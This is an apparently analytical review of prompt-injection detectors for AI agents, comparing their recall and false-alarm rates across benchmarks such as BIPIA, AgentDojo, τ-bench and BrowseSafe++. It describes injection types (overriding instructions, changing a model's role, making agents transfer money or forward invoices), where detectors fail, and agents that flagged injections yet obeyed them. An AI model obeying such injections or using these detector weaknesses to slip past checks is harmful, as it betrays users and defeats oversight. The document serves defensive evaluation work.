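Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. Of these, 53 were ranked in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 in the opposite order, so τ was 0.01. PIGuard is the obvious outlier, but leaving it out would raise τ only to 0.12.

| Rankings compared | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Kendall's τ |
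|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on BIPIA and AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 |
| Recall on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 |
| Recall on BIPIA and τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 |

Results on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, agreed no more closely than results on τ-bench and BIPIA. Much of the disagreement between the agent benchmarks came from Prismor, which did far better on AgentDojo, and Sheltron, which did far better on τ-bench.

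None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the rankings are unrelated. With only fifteen detectors, τ would have to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Several of the detectors are also versions of one another. It is safer to conclude that a high rank on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high rank on another, and the results for PIGuard and Prismor are enough to establish that.

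The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate, the share of clean tool outputs they flagged, was more consistent across the two benchmarks. Liu found a τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. ProtectAI's second version, for instance, flagged 30.1% of the clean outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. But the first Prompt Guard's rate fell from 31.9% to 4.8%, and Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%.

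Part of the difference between 0.67 and the lower figures may come from how Liu measured the two rates. The false-positive rates all use a threshold of 0.5, so a detector that flags text readily will rank high on both benchmarks. Recall at 1% FPR removes that source of agreement, because Liu reset the threshold for each benchmark.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary writing did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second version flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but a larger share of tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of a mixture of documentation, emails and web text but 0.9% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and none of τ-bench's.

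### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard had a good reputation before Liu's test. A Mozilla.ai blog post, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, compared open detectors on BIPIA. It found that PIGuard caught 96% of the injected emails and 94% of the injected tables, and concluded that it was effective against indirect injection. The harmless texts in that comparison were ordinary prompts from another dataset, and the published precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them.

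PIGuard, first called InjecGuard, is the detector that Li and Liu (a different Liu) built alongside NotInject. Its developers published the training data, so Liu could search it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and clean document. The training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks that BIPIA sets aside for training, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

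The training data contained none of the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing. Liu used only those attacks for the main results, which lowered PIGuard's recall from 97.9% to 95.1%. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice, but the same people wrote the attacks in both halves, and the attacks are inserted into the same kinds of document. The 95.1% therefore measures PIGuard's recall on new attacks similar to those it was trained on.

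PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but only in short prompts that paired the instruction with a general request, never inside a tool's output. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of these 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine, so training on the exact wording gave it no visible advantage.

But nine instructions is a small sample. If PIGuard gave the same verdict on every output containing a given instruction, 55.8% would amount to about five of the nine, with a Wilson interval of roughly 27% to 81%. The nine could also be easier to detect than the other 53, which would hide a real benefit from training. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

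Horizon-Labs' training data supports the same conclusion. Its developers published the script that assembles the data, and Liu searched the five sources that contain injections aimed at agents. Liu found no exact copies of BIPIA's attacks, AgentDojo's templates or InjecAgent's instructions, but the sources did contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that whether a detector works on an input depends more on how closely the input's form resembles its training inputs than on whether it has seen the attack's wording before.

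Liu also tried five other AgentDojo templates, two of them variants of one already used. The leading detectors did slightly better on these than on the first three. Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% and Prismor caught 79.4%. Changing the words around the attacker's request made much less difference than moving to another benchmark.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that further training raised PIGuard's recall on a new collection of injections. The original PIGuard caught 24.0% of the injections that told the model to act immediately and 47.1% of those that told it to wait for a trigger. After further training on examples from the collection, it caught about 94% of each type. The test examples were not used in training but came from the same collection, so the result shows that PIGuard could learn to detect these injections, but not that it would detect those from another source.

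The form of the training inputs doesn't explain every result. Sheltron was trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Both Prompt Guard 2 models did much better, although their documentation mentions no such training. The wording of an attack may also matter. Prismor's *prompt-guard-1.5b*, which was trained on about 10,000 labelled prompts, did well on AgentDojo. Liu suggests that this is because AgentDojo's templates address the model directly, as direct injections do, whereas InjecAgent's instructions read more like ordinary requests.

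Liu could search the training data of only two detectors, and only for exact copies of the test attacks. Such a search misses paraphrases and attacks made from the same templates, so Horizon-Labs may have trained on close variants.

### What the attacker wants

Every injection in AgentDojo and InjecAgent asks the agent to take some action, such as sending money or forwarding a message. BIPIA's injections are more varied. Liu split the BIPIA results by the benchmark's five groups, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of clean BIPIA documents.

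The hardest group to detect was "task-irrelevant" injections, which ask the model to do an unrelated and mostly harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard came next with 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. This group includes the kind of request that Biswas dropped from *Confidently Wrong* because a detector could reasonably ignore it.

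Other detectors missed different kinds of injections. Sheltron caught 87% of injections that changed how the model answered the user's question and 88% of those with a specific aim such as fraud, but only 16% of the code attacks that actively damage a system. The prompted Qwen model caught 61% of those code attacks and 1% of the injections that changed the model's answer.

Qwen's result may be due more to the prompt than to the model. Liu asked the model only about unrequested actions or tasks, and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. Liu tried only one wording of the prompt, and Fomin's experiment suggests that another might have produced a very different figure.

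Every injection in AgentDojo is meant to make the agent take an action, so Horizon-Labs' high recall there doesn't show how often it would catch a planted request to answer in Base64.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

A false alarm on a tool output can stop the whole task, so Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its clean outputs. The table shows both rates at a threshold of 0.5.

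| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

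If a task produces $k$ outputs and the detector flags each clean one independently with probability $f$, the chance that it blocks the task is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

AgentDojo's tasks produce 3.5 tool outputs on average, so a false-positive rate of 1% per output would block about 3% of tasks. The longest tasks need 18 tool calls, and the same rate would block about 17% of those. An operator whose agents make hundreds of calls per task needs a false-positive rate far below 1% per output.

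The formula is only approximate because false alarms are not independent. The first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI's second version but blocked far fewer tasks, because its false alarms fell more often within the same tasks. One false alarm is enough to block a task, so further ones in the same task add nothing to the total.

Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier run a ProtectAI classifier alongside a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, where the agent stopped as soon as the classifier flagged anything. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed correctly fell from 50.0% without the classifier to 21.1% with it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar fall for GPT-4o under another attack, from 60.9% to 32.0%. These figures combine tasks lost to false alarms with tasks lost because the classifier correctly detected an injection. Liu's figures for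 clean tasks isolate the effect of false alarms, although the agent would have failed some of the blocked tasks anyway.

Formatting causes many of the false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from software documentation, but only 5.6% after Liu removed markup such as table tags and links. Tool outputs in AgentDojo label each value with a key, such as "message". Removing these keys reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while recall stayed at about 74%.

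Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Labeling the text as a tool result instead of "other" lowered its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. An evaluator who left the label at "other" would have judged the detector useless for that agent.

But cleaning up the format did little for recall at a strict threshold. Removing the keys raised PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo at 1% FPR only from 2.1% to 3.0%, and that of ProtectAI's second version from 0.5% to 13.2%. The more specific label lowered Sheltron's recall there from 30.3% to 20.1%. An operator who measured only false alarms at the default threshold would have seen a large improvement in all three detectors and missed that they were little better at separating injections from harmless outputs.

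### Simulated tools and fixed attacks

The sensitivity to formatting makes it risky to apply Liu's percentages to a real agent. AgentDojo and τ-bench return short, tidy records that their developers or a language model made up, while real tools also return web pages, error messages and long documents. Some of AgentDojo's tasks also had faults, and *agentdojo inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalogue, fixes several bugs and removes low-quality tasks. Liu expects the relative results that held on both benchmarks to carry over to real agents better than the exact rates.

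Liu also took ready-made attacks from public benchmarks and did not adapt them to the detector. Liu therefore treats the recall figures as upper bounds for an attacker who knows which detector is in use and adapts to it. Recall could exceed these figures against real attackers who use crude or common injections, which might be easier to detect than AgentDojo's.

The comparison covers only detectors that Liu could download and run, so it has no results for closed commercial services such as Lakera Guard or Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Customers of these services could replay an agent's calls and submit the outputs, but they couldn't check whether the service was trained on the benchmark, because they can't see the training data.

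## Detectors that are told what the user asked for

Most of the detectors in Liu's comparison read a tool output without any information about the user's task, and sometimes the text alone is not enough to tell whether it contains an injection. Suppose an email with an invoice attached includes the sentence "forward this to the finance team". If a colleague wrote it and the user only wants to know the amount due, the sentence is ordinary content addressed to the user. If the user told the agent to do whatever the email asks, forwarding the invoice is part of the task. If a fraudster wrote the sentence hoping that an agent summarising the email would forward the invoice, it is an injection.

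A test that gives each text a single label can't capture this, because the correct label depends on both the text and the user's request. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) therefore receives both, and its rules count an instruction in the text as an injection if it is unrelated to the user's task or goes beyond it. Even with both, a detector couldn't tell the colleague's email from the fraudster's if they contained the same words and reached the agent with the same user request, because only the sender's identity would differ.

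### How nokast-secureRAG's examples were made

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Abhishek Rai trained a small detector, nokast-secureRAG, to read a user's question together with a document fetched to answer it. A language model with 35 billion parameters wrote 5,233 such examples and labelled 3,116 "safe", 1,917 "malicious-instruction" and 200 "suspicious". The safe examples include documentation with harmless instructions. The attacks appear only in the document and try to override the assistant's instructions, change its role, extract personal data or corrupt a knowledge base. In the suspicious examples, the document contains an instruction that doesn't fit the question but isn't clearly an attack.

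A larger model from a different family then labelled every example without access to the first label, and the two labels matched for 95.0% of the examples. Rai trained the detector on 3,835 examples with matching labels and tested it on another 659. The published detectors in the comparison received only the document, because they accept a single text.

| Detector | Received the question | Recall | FPR |
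|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | Yes | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| The same model before training | Yes | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | No | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | No | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Pattern rules | No | 68.8% | 12.9% |

Giving the model the user's question clearly wasn't enough, since the untrained model had it and still missed almost nine in ten attacks. ProtectAI's classifier had neither the question nor training on Rai's examples, so we can't separate the effects of the two from the table.

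The trained detector caught 309 of the 311 attacks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. The test had only six examples in the "suspicious" class, so it provides almost no evidence about performance on that class. The detector labelled one of the six correctly and labelled four of the others malicious.

### What the 99.4% measures

The same model wrote the training and test examples. Rai checked for near-copies and found none. About 80% of the four-word sequences in the malicious test documents appeared nowhere in the training data. But the attack templates recur by design. The most similar pair used the same template, once in a research paper's abstract and once in a list of symptoms. The 99.4% therefore measures recall on familiar kinds of attack in new documents. Fomin measured something similar with an ordinary split, and the scores fell when whole datasets were left out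 of training.

Rai tried only one outside collection, PoisonedRAG, which contains fluent passages with false answers, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season. The trained detector flagged 0.7% of 300 passages, and the untrained model flagged 14.3%. These passages contain no instructions, so they aren't prompt injections, and the result doesn't show how well the detector would catch injections from another source.

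The test is also easier than the full set of examples because Rai dropped those on which the two labelling models disagreed. This removed 81 of the 740 test examples (11%) but only 4% of the training examples. It protects the test against wrong labels, but ambiguous examples are the most likely to be dropped. Many of the 81 came from a group that Rai had written to test whether a detector uses context.

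### One sentence in two documents

That group consists of 120 "flip pairs". Each pair puts the same sentence into two documents, one where it is legitimate and one where it is an attempt to hijack the assistant. For example, a command to delete earlier output belongs in the manual for a disk utility but not in a news article. A detector passes a pair only if it labels both documents correctly. nokast-secureRAG passed 75.0% of the pairs, ProtectAI's classifier 54.2%, the pattern rules 17.5% and Prompt-Guard-86M 9.2%. Prompt-Guard flagged so much harmless text that it rarely labeled both documents correctly, despite its 90% recall in the main test.

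A detector that isn't given the user's question can still pass these pairs, because it reads the whole document and the text around the shared sentence differs. ProtectAI's classifier passed more than half the pairs that way. Rai argues that such a detector must do badly because it gives the shared sentence the same label everywhere. That would be true if the document stayed the same and only the question changed, since the detector would give the same answer both times and fail every pair.

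The labels are doubtful too, so some of nokast-secureRAG's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. The second labelling model rejected at least one label in roughly half of the flip pairs, but Rai kept all 120 pairs for this test, arguing that the way they were constructed made their labels reliable. nokast-secureRAG contradicted 30 of the 240 labels. It made only about 17 errors on the 659 agreed examples, which include the undisputed halves of the flip pairs, so at least 13 of the 30 contradicted labels were ones the second model had also rejected.

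Rai tested more directly what the question contributes by leaving it blank. On the 659 examples, nokast-secureRAG's recall fell only from 99.4% to 98.7% (two more missed attacks), and its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8% (four more false alarms). The detector could evidently recognise most of the attacks from the document alone. Rai didn't repeat this test on the full set of flip pairs, where the question should matter more.

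Pairing each document with a question from a different example left recall at 99.0% but raised the false-positive rate to 8.5%. Rai counted these flags as false alarms because each document kept its original label. But if the label depends on the question, some of the flags may be correct. Instructions for wiping a disk fit a question about wiping disks, but they would arguably belong in the "suspicious" class if the question were about the weather.

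### Instructions that fit the task

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled instructions by whether they fit the task. They had GPT-4o invent ten agents in each of eight fields, such as shopping and coding, and write user requests and tool outputs for them. Each agent has about 200 outputs with a "misaligned" instruction that conflicts with the user's request, 100 with an "aligned" instruction that fits it, and 100 that only give information.

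In one example, the user asks about promotions on fashion items. The plain output lists the discounts, and the aligned version adds a suggestion to check the product pages for codes. The misaligned version instead contains a question about which expensive items people nearby have on their wishlists. Some misaligned outputs add the injection to a normal answer, while others contain only the injection. The labels come from what GPT-4o was told to write.

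The AlignSentinel detector uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of text influences the model's processing of another. It collects the weights between every token of the tool output and every token of the user's request, and a small classifier uses them to assign one of the three classes. Jia and colleagues trained it on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two.

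They published error rates for each field. The table gives averages over the eight fields, with miss rates converted to recall. Only misaligned outputs count as attacks, so flagging a helpful suggestion is a false positive.

| Detector | Uses the request | Trained on this data | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, better version | Yes | Yes | Nearly 100% | About 0% |
| Text classifier | No | Yes | 95% | 1% |
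| Classifier of changes in internal activity | Yes | Yes | 76% | 20% |
| Attention Tracker | Yes | No | 86% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | No | No | 11% | 0% |

(A separate summary in the paper gives AlignSentinel a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly worse than the results by field.)

The text classifier is the most informative comparison, because Jia and colleagues trained it on the same examples but showed it only the tool output. It still caught 95% of the injections, so a detector doesn't need the user's request to catch most of them. GPT-4o's wording may make many of them recognizable. In the fashion example, the aligned suggestion is advice to a shopper, while the injection asks the assistant for information. The classifier of internal activity used the request and had the same training, but did much worse than the text classifier.

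The task mattered more in a second test, which used direct injections. The operator's instructions set a constraint, such as avoiding infinite loops in generated code. Half of the user messages didn't mention the constraint, and the rest either contradicted it or restated it in other words. A text classifier that read only the user's message averaged about 83% recall with a false-positive rate of 13%, and missed 72% of the injections to teaching agents. AlignSentinel, which compared the message with the operator's instructions, again made almost no errors.

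Jia and colleagues, unlike Rai, also tested their detector on instructions from other sources. The more relevant of the two sources is IHEval, an existing collection with both fitting and conflicting instructions. On IHEval's tool outputs, the better version of AlignSentinel had error rates that rounded to 0% with each of three underlying models. On user messages, it caught 90% to 96% of the conflicting instructions, with false-positive rates of up to 6%. This is good evidence that the detector learned more than patterns specific to GPT-4o. It is less clear how much the result depends on the user's request, because Jia and colleagues didn't run the text classifier on IHEval.

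### Checking an agent's actions against the user's goal

A detector can also look at what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check in the company's Guardrails software that gives a language model the user's goal and the agent's recent activity. Before a tool call, the model judges whether the call serves the goal. If the user asked about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the check stops the transfer. After the call, the model judges whether the returned data fits the request.

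For the published test, OpenAI ran AgentDojo's tasks with one of its attack templates planted in the data. This produced 1,046 records of an agent's activity, 949 positive and 97 negative, to which OpenAI added 537 synthetic positives. OpenAI does not explain how it labeled the records. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so the 97 negatives are probably one attack-free run of each. If OpenAI labeled every run with a planted injection as positive, some positives would be runs in which the agent ignored the injection and did nothing wrong.

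An older version of the documentation, which OpenAI has since moved, reports a test on 1,000 synthetic records, half of them positive. The table gives each test's recall at 1% FPR for the four models that appear in both.

| Model running the check | Older test, synthetic only | Newer test, mostly AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 99.8% | 58.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
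| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 98.6% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's update *Making evals multi-turn. Updating PI sys prompt* changed the test data by introducing AgentDojo and also revised the instructions given to the checking model.

The recalls of zero come largely from the small number of harmless records. One false alarm among 97 is a rate of 1.03%, so a limit of 1% allows none. The threshold therefore has to be above the highest score of any harmless record, and if a model gives even one of them its maximum score, recall falls to zero.

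At a threshold that caught at least 95% of the positives, the default model's precision was 99.86%, which works out to about two false alarms. With no false alarms allowed, its recall was zero. Two false alarms among 97 negatives is a false-positive rate of 2.1%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.6% to 7%, so the test can't establish whether the check would meet a 1% limit in use.

The precision is inflated because 94% of the records are positive. With the same recall and false-positive rate but only one attack per thousand records, it would be about 4%.

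### A detector that did worse with the request

Liu found that giving a detector the user's request can lower its recall. Sheltron, the 68-million-parameter classifier that did well on τ-bench, has an input field for a trusted user goal. When Liu put the request there, recall at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0% on AgentDojo, from 95.2% to 65.4% on τ-bench and from 57.2% to 8.0% on BIPIA. At the default threshold, Sheltron flagged 69.7% of clean τ-bench outputs with the request, up from 4.4% without it.

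Training is the most likely explanation. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the field, and Liu suggests that the combined input may be unlike anything in the training data. Rai's model was also given the question, and it caught few attacks before it was trained on questions and documents together but nearly all of them afterward.

Sheltron may also have treated the request as an injection. The request is an instruction to an assistant, and a classifier that looks for such instructions might raise its score whenever one is present, even in the trusted field. That would fit the jump in false alarms on τ-bench. Giving Sheltron requests from unrelated tasks would help test this. If they raised the scores of clean outputs just as much, the classifier would be reacting to the presence of a request rather than its meaning.

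Chance probably played some part on AgentDojo, where one or two harmless outputs determine the threshold. It can't easily explain the fall on τ-bench, which has 1,533 harmless outputs. Sheltron's overall ranking of AgentDojo outputs improved when it was given the request. It scored a random injected output above a random harmless one 91% of the time, up from 86%. The request must have helped with many outputs but left a few harmless ones with very high scores, and those few determine the result at a 1% limit.

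Liu also gave the user's request to two prompted general-purpose models, which did much better than Sheltron on AgentDojo, with recall above 55%. But Liu never ran them without the request, so their results don't show how much it helped.

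## Real web injections paired with clean copies of the page

In the tests described so far, people or language models wrote most of the injections specifically for testing. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the AI company Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, mostly uses wild injections, meaning ones found in real material. These come from web pages that a publicly deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each injected page has a clean copy as its matched control.

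### Web tests without clean copies

Yinuo Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, collected 991 pieces of malicious text from five published attacks on web agents, along with 2,707 harmless pieces. They matched the two groups by category but not by page. For example, the harmless emails and messages came from public collections for testing spam filters, while the malicious ones came from a recent attack on agents.

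Even with the categories matched, a detector could pass the harmless emails for their subject or style. A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't show that the detector recognises attacks and not just differences between sources, though Liu and colleagues argue that it does. They checked for this problem only in image captions, by regenerating the harmless ones with the captioning model that had produced the malicious ones. No text detector raised a false alarm on either version. They also acknowledge that the emails and text messages may not resemble what web agents read.

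GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, caught 96% of the malicious web text from one attack and 40% of the malicious captions that contained an explicit instruction. It caught none of the malicious text that lacked an explicit instruction, such as a caption that gave a false price. Much of that text isn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, so the 0% recall may be due as much to differing definitions as to a weakness in the detector.

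Another attack used pop-ups. No single text detector caught more than 1% of the pop-up text, but GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots that showed the pop-ups. The clean screenshots didn't show the same pages with a harmless pop-up, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to the pop-ups themselves rather than their instructions.

For *BrowseSafe*, the predecessor of *BrowseSafe++*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built 14,719 complete web pages by wrapping text from real websites in generated page code. They added distractors to both injected and clean pages. These are harmless features that resemble hiding places for injections, such as the invisible form fields that many websites use for security.

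Distractors lowered balanced accuracy, averaged over more than 20 models, from about 90% on pages with none to 81% on pages with three. It changed little as the number rose to 12. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Distractors stop a detector from succeeding by flagging every hidden field, but the injected and clean pages were different pages and could still differ in other ways.

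### From a million pages to 38,675 pairs

The browser agent already used two filters to look for injections, a classifier built on a language model and a set of 25 text patterns. *BrowseSafe++* took all of the approximately 603,000 pages that the classifier had flagged, and up to 3,000 pages a day that matched a pattern. It also carried over 7,297 injections from the earlier test. The table shows how many remained after each step.

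| Step | From live browsing | From the earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 | 7,297 |
| Vote on whether there is an injection | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| Rewrite the page | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| Convert to four formats and check | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| Final review | 32,187 | 6,488 |

For the vote, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. A page stayed if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection, and only 5.3% of the pages from live browsing stayed. Google got a similar result when it searched for injections. Most of its simple pattern matches were harmless, and many of those were in articles and research papers about prompt injection.

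All 7,297 older injections passed the vote, which was in effect a fault-seeding test of the voters. The voters evidently miss very few generated injections, though they may miss more of those found in the wild. The researchers report no similar test of the filters that picked the candidates.

Real pages contain private information, so Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each one, replacing names, brands and most of the prose with invented text in the same language and layout. The injection kept its original wording. Other models checked the rewritten pages, and people reviewed about a tenth of them.

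The researchers then inserted the injection into the rewritten page and kept a version without it as the control. They converted both versions from HTML into Markdown (plain text with light markup), an accessibility tree (the simplified outline that a browser prepares for screen readers), and a screenshot.

The researchers kept a pair only if the injection appeared in all four formats and the clean copy passed as harmless in all four. If a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again, up to three times. This step removed 30% of the remaining wild injections but only 5% of the older ones, so the final wild injections aren't a random sample even of those that passed the vote.

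### Recall on the test pairs

The researchers set aside 9,175 pairs for testing and asked 16 models whether each page contained an injection. They showed the models one page in one format at a time, without the user's request. They gave every model a detection prompt from the earlier test, in which nearly all the attacks were attempts to extract data. Only about a fifth of the injections in the new collection are, so a prompt written for this collection might give different results.

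The main results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models in all three text formats, at 91.3% to 91.6%, with a false-positive rate of 13.8% to 15.1%. The main results don't include its recall, but the other figures determine it. Half the test pages are injected and half are clean, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that the model passes. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 91.10% and its false-positive rate 14.32%, which gives

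$$\text{recall} = 2 \times 0.9110 - (1 - 0.1432) \approx 0.965.$$

The recall figures in the table are calculated from the published scores in the same way, with an adjustment where a model gave no answer for some pages. All the figures are for HTML.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on this collection) | 98.3% | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 96.5% | 14.3% |
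| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2% | 98.9% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5% | 79.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.1% | 76.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 97.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 11.1% | 1.4% |

F1 on a balanced test favours detectors that flag a lot. One that flagged every page would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, which is far above Llama's 19.8%, although Llama flagged injected pages more often than clean ones.

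The ranking can also mislead an operator whose traffic contains few attacks. Suppose ten pages in 10,000 carry an injection and the rates in the table apply. Sonnet 5 would catch all or nearly all ten and raise about 2,500 false alarms. Opus 5.5 would catch eight and raise about 400. Sonnet 5 has the higher F1, but many operators would prefer Opus 5.5.

Refusals matter even more for Claude Fable 5.1, which declined to answer on 42% of the injected HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. The right figures for its recall and false-positive rate depend on what the operator's software does with a refusal. With refusals excluded, recall was about 90% and the false-positive rate was 6.5%. Counting refusals as flags raises recall to 94% and the false-positive rate to 23.6%. If the software let a page through whenever the model refused, recall would be about 52%.

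### What the clean copies add

A detector that reacts only to a page's topic, layout or source will give the same verdict on both pages of a pair, so its recall will equal its false-positive rate. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which a detector flags only the injected page, and $c$ the share in which it flags only the clean one. Pairs in which it flags both count equally towards recall and false positives, so

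$$\text{recall} - \text{FPR} = b - c.$$

For GPT-6 Astra on HTML, the difference is 82.2 percentage points. The model missed 3.5% of the injected pages, so $c$ is at most 3.5% and $b$ is between 82.2% and 85.7%. In the pairs counted by $b$, the model flagged the page with the injection and passed the same page without it. In another 11% to 14% of pairs it flagged both pages, so it might have flagged the injected page without recognising the injection. Separating these two groups requires paired pages.

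The clean copy of each page has nothing where the injection was, so a detector that reacted to any out-of-place text would score just as well as one that recognised instructions. Heimann and colleagues tested for this by planting harmless passages in contracts.

Clean copies also don't give the false-positive rate on ordinary browsing. Most come from pages that one of the agent's filters had selected and that turned out to contain an injection. Such pages may have more text about AI or more commands than a typical page. GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate of 14.3% may therefore be too high for normal traffic, but confirming this would require a test on ordinary pages.

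### A detector trained on the same collection

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector at the top of the table, on the other 29,500 pairs. It is much smaller than the leading prompted models and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for them. It also produces a score, so the researchers could choose a stricter threshold using separate pairs. This gave a recall of about 97% on HTML at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, about 84% on Markdown at 0.9%, and about 83% on accessibility trees at 1.2%.

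Those are strong results, but the detector had the advantage of training on pairs from the same source. All 24 attack types and all 12 kinds of website in the collection appear in both training and testing. If the collection is nearly as repetitive as the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in the wild, many test injections will be close variants of training ones.

In the earlier test, Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on their own collection. Its F1 was 90.5% on an ordinary split and 93.5% on unseen websites, but it fell to 86.3% on unseen attack types and 78.8% when injections appeared in kinds of places that it hadn't seen in training. Clean copies don't prevent these drops, because they control for the page and not for the attack.

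Rewriting may also have created a new dataset shortcut. Haiku wrote most of the text around the injection but not the injection itself, so a trained detector could learn to spot the passage that Haiku didn't write. Inserting an injection may also leave traces in the HTML that disappear when the page is converted to Markdown, which would fit BrowseSafe-Guard's much higher recall on HTML. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't trained on the pairs, had almost the same F1 in every text format.

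In a test on 1,024 tasks, BrowseSafe-Guard screened Markdown pages for an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections and 6.9% of the clean ones. With no attack present, the agent completed 91.2% of its tasks with the detector and 97.9% without it.

### How page format changes recall

The same injection on the same page can be easier to detect in one format than in another. DeepSeek V3.1 caught about 77% of injections in HTML, 69% in accessibility trees and 61% in Markdown. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 17% in HTML to 11% in Markdown, so part of the drop in recall came from the model flagging less overall.

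In Markdown, recall fell by 4 percentage points for injections that told the model to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for three other types, including those that tried to change the model's role. The researchers cut Markdown inputs off at 40,000 characters, so an injection near the end of a long page may not have reached the model.

Screenshots produced the largest change. GPT-5.4 nano's recall fell from about 90% on accessibility trees to 25% on screenshots, and its false-positive rate fell from 39% to 7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's recall fell only from 90% to about 83%.

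Checking a page in several formats catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B had a recall of 73.7% in its best single format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. The model flagged 35% of clean accessibility trees, so its combined false-positive rate must be at least that high and could be as high as 80%.

The researchers emphasise that detector rankings change with the format, but the rankings changed much less than they did between BIPIA and AgentDojo in Liu's comparison, where about half of the pairs of detectors swapped order. Only 14 of the 136 pairs swapped order between HTML and Markdown, nearly all of them with very similar F1 scores on HTML, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.79. A detector that does very well in one text format will probably do well in another, but an operator should still measure recall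 in the format the agent reads.

A page's format can also affect whether an attack works. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed up to 8% of the injections in pages converted to plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when pages kept their structure. Stripping the markup from a page may therefore make an injection both harder to detect and more likely to succeed, although the two studies used different models and injections.

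### Injections that models flagged and still obeyed

Fifteen of the models in *BrowseSafe++* also acted as agents. In each trial, a model received an injected page and tried to carry out the user's task, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's answer or tool calls followed the injection. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those cases (74%), the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test.

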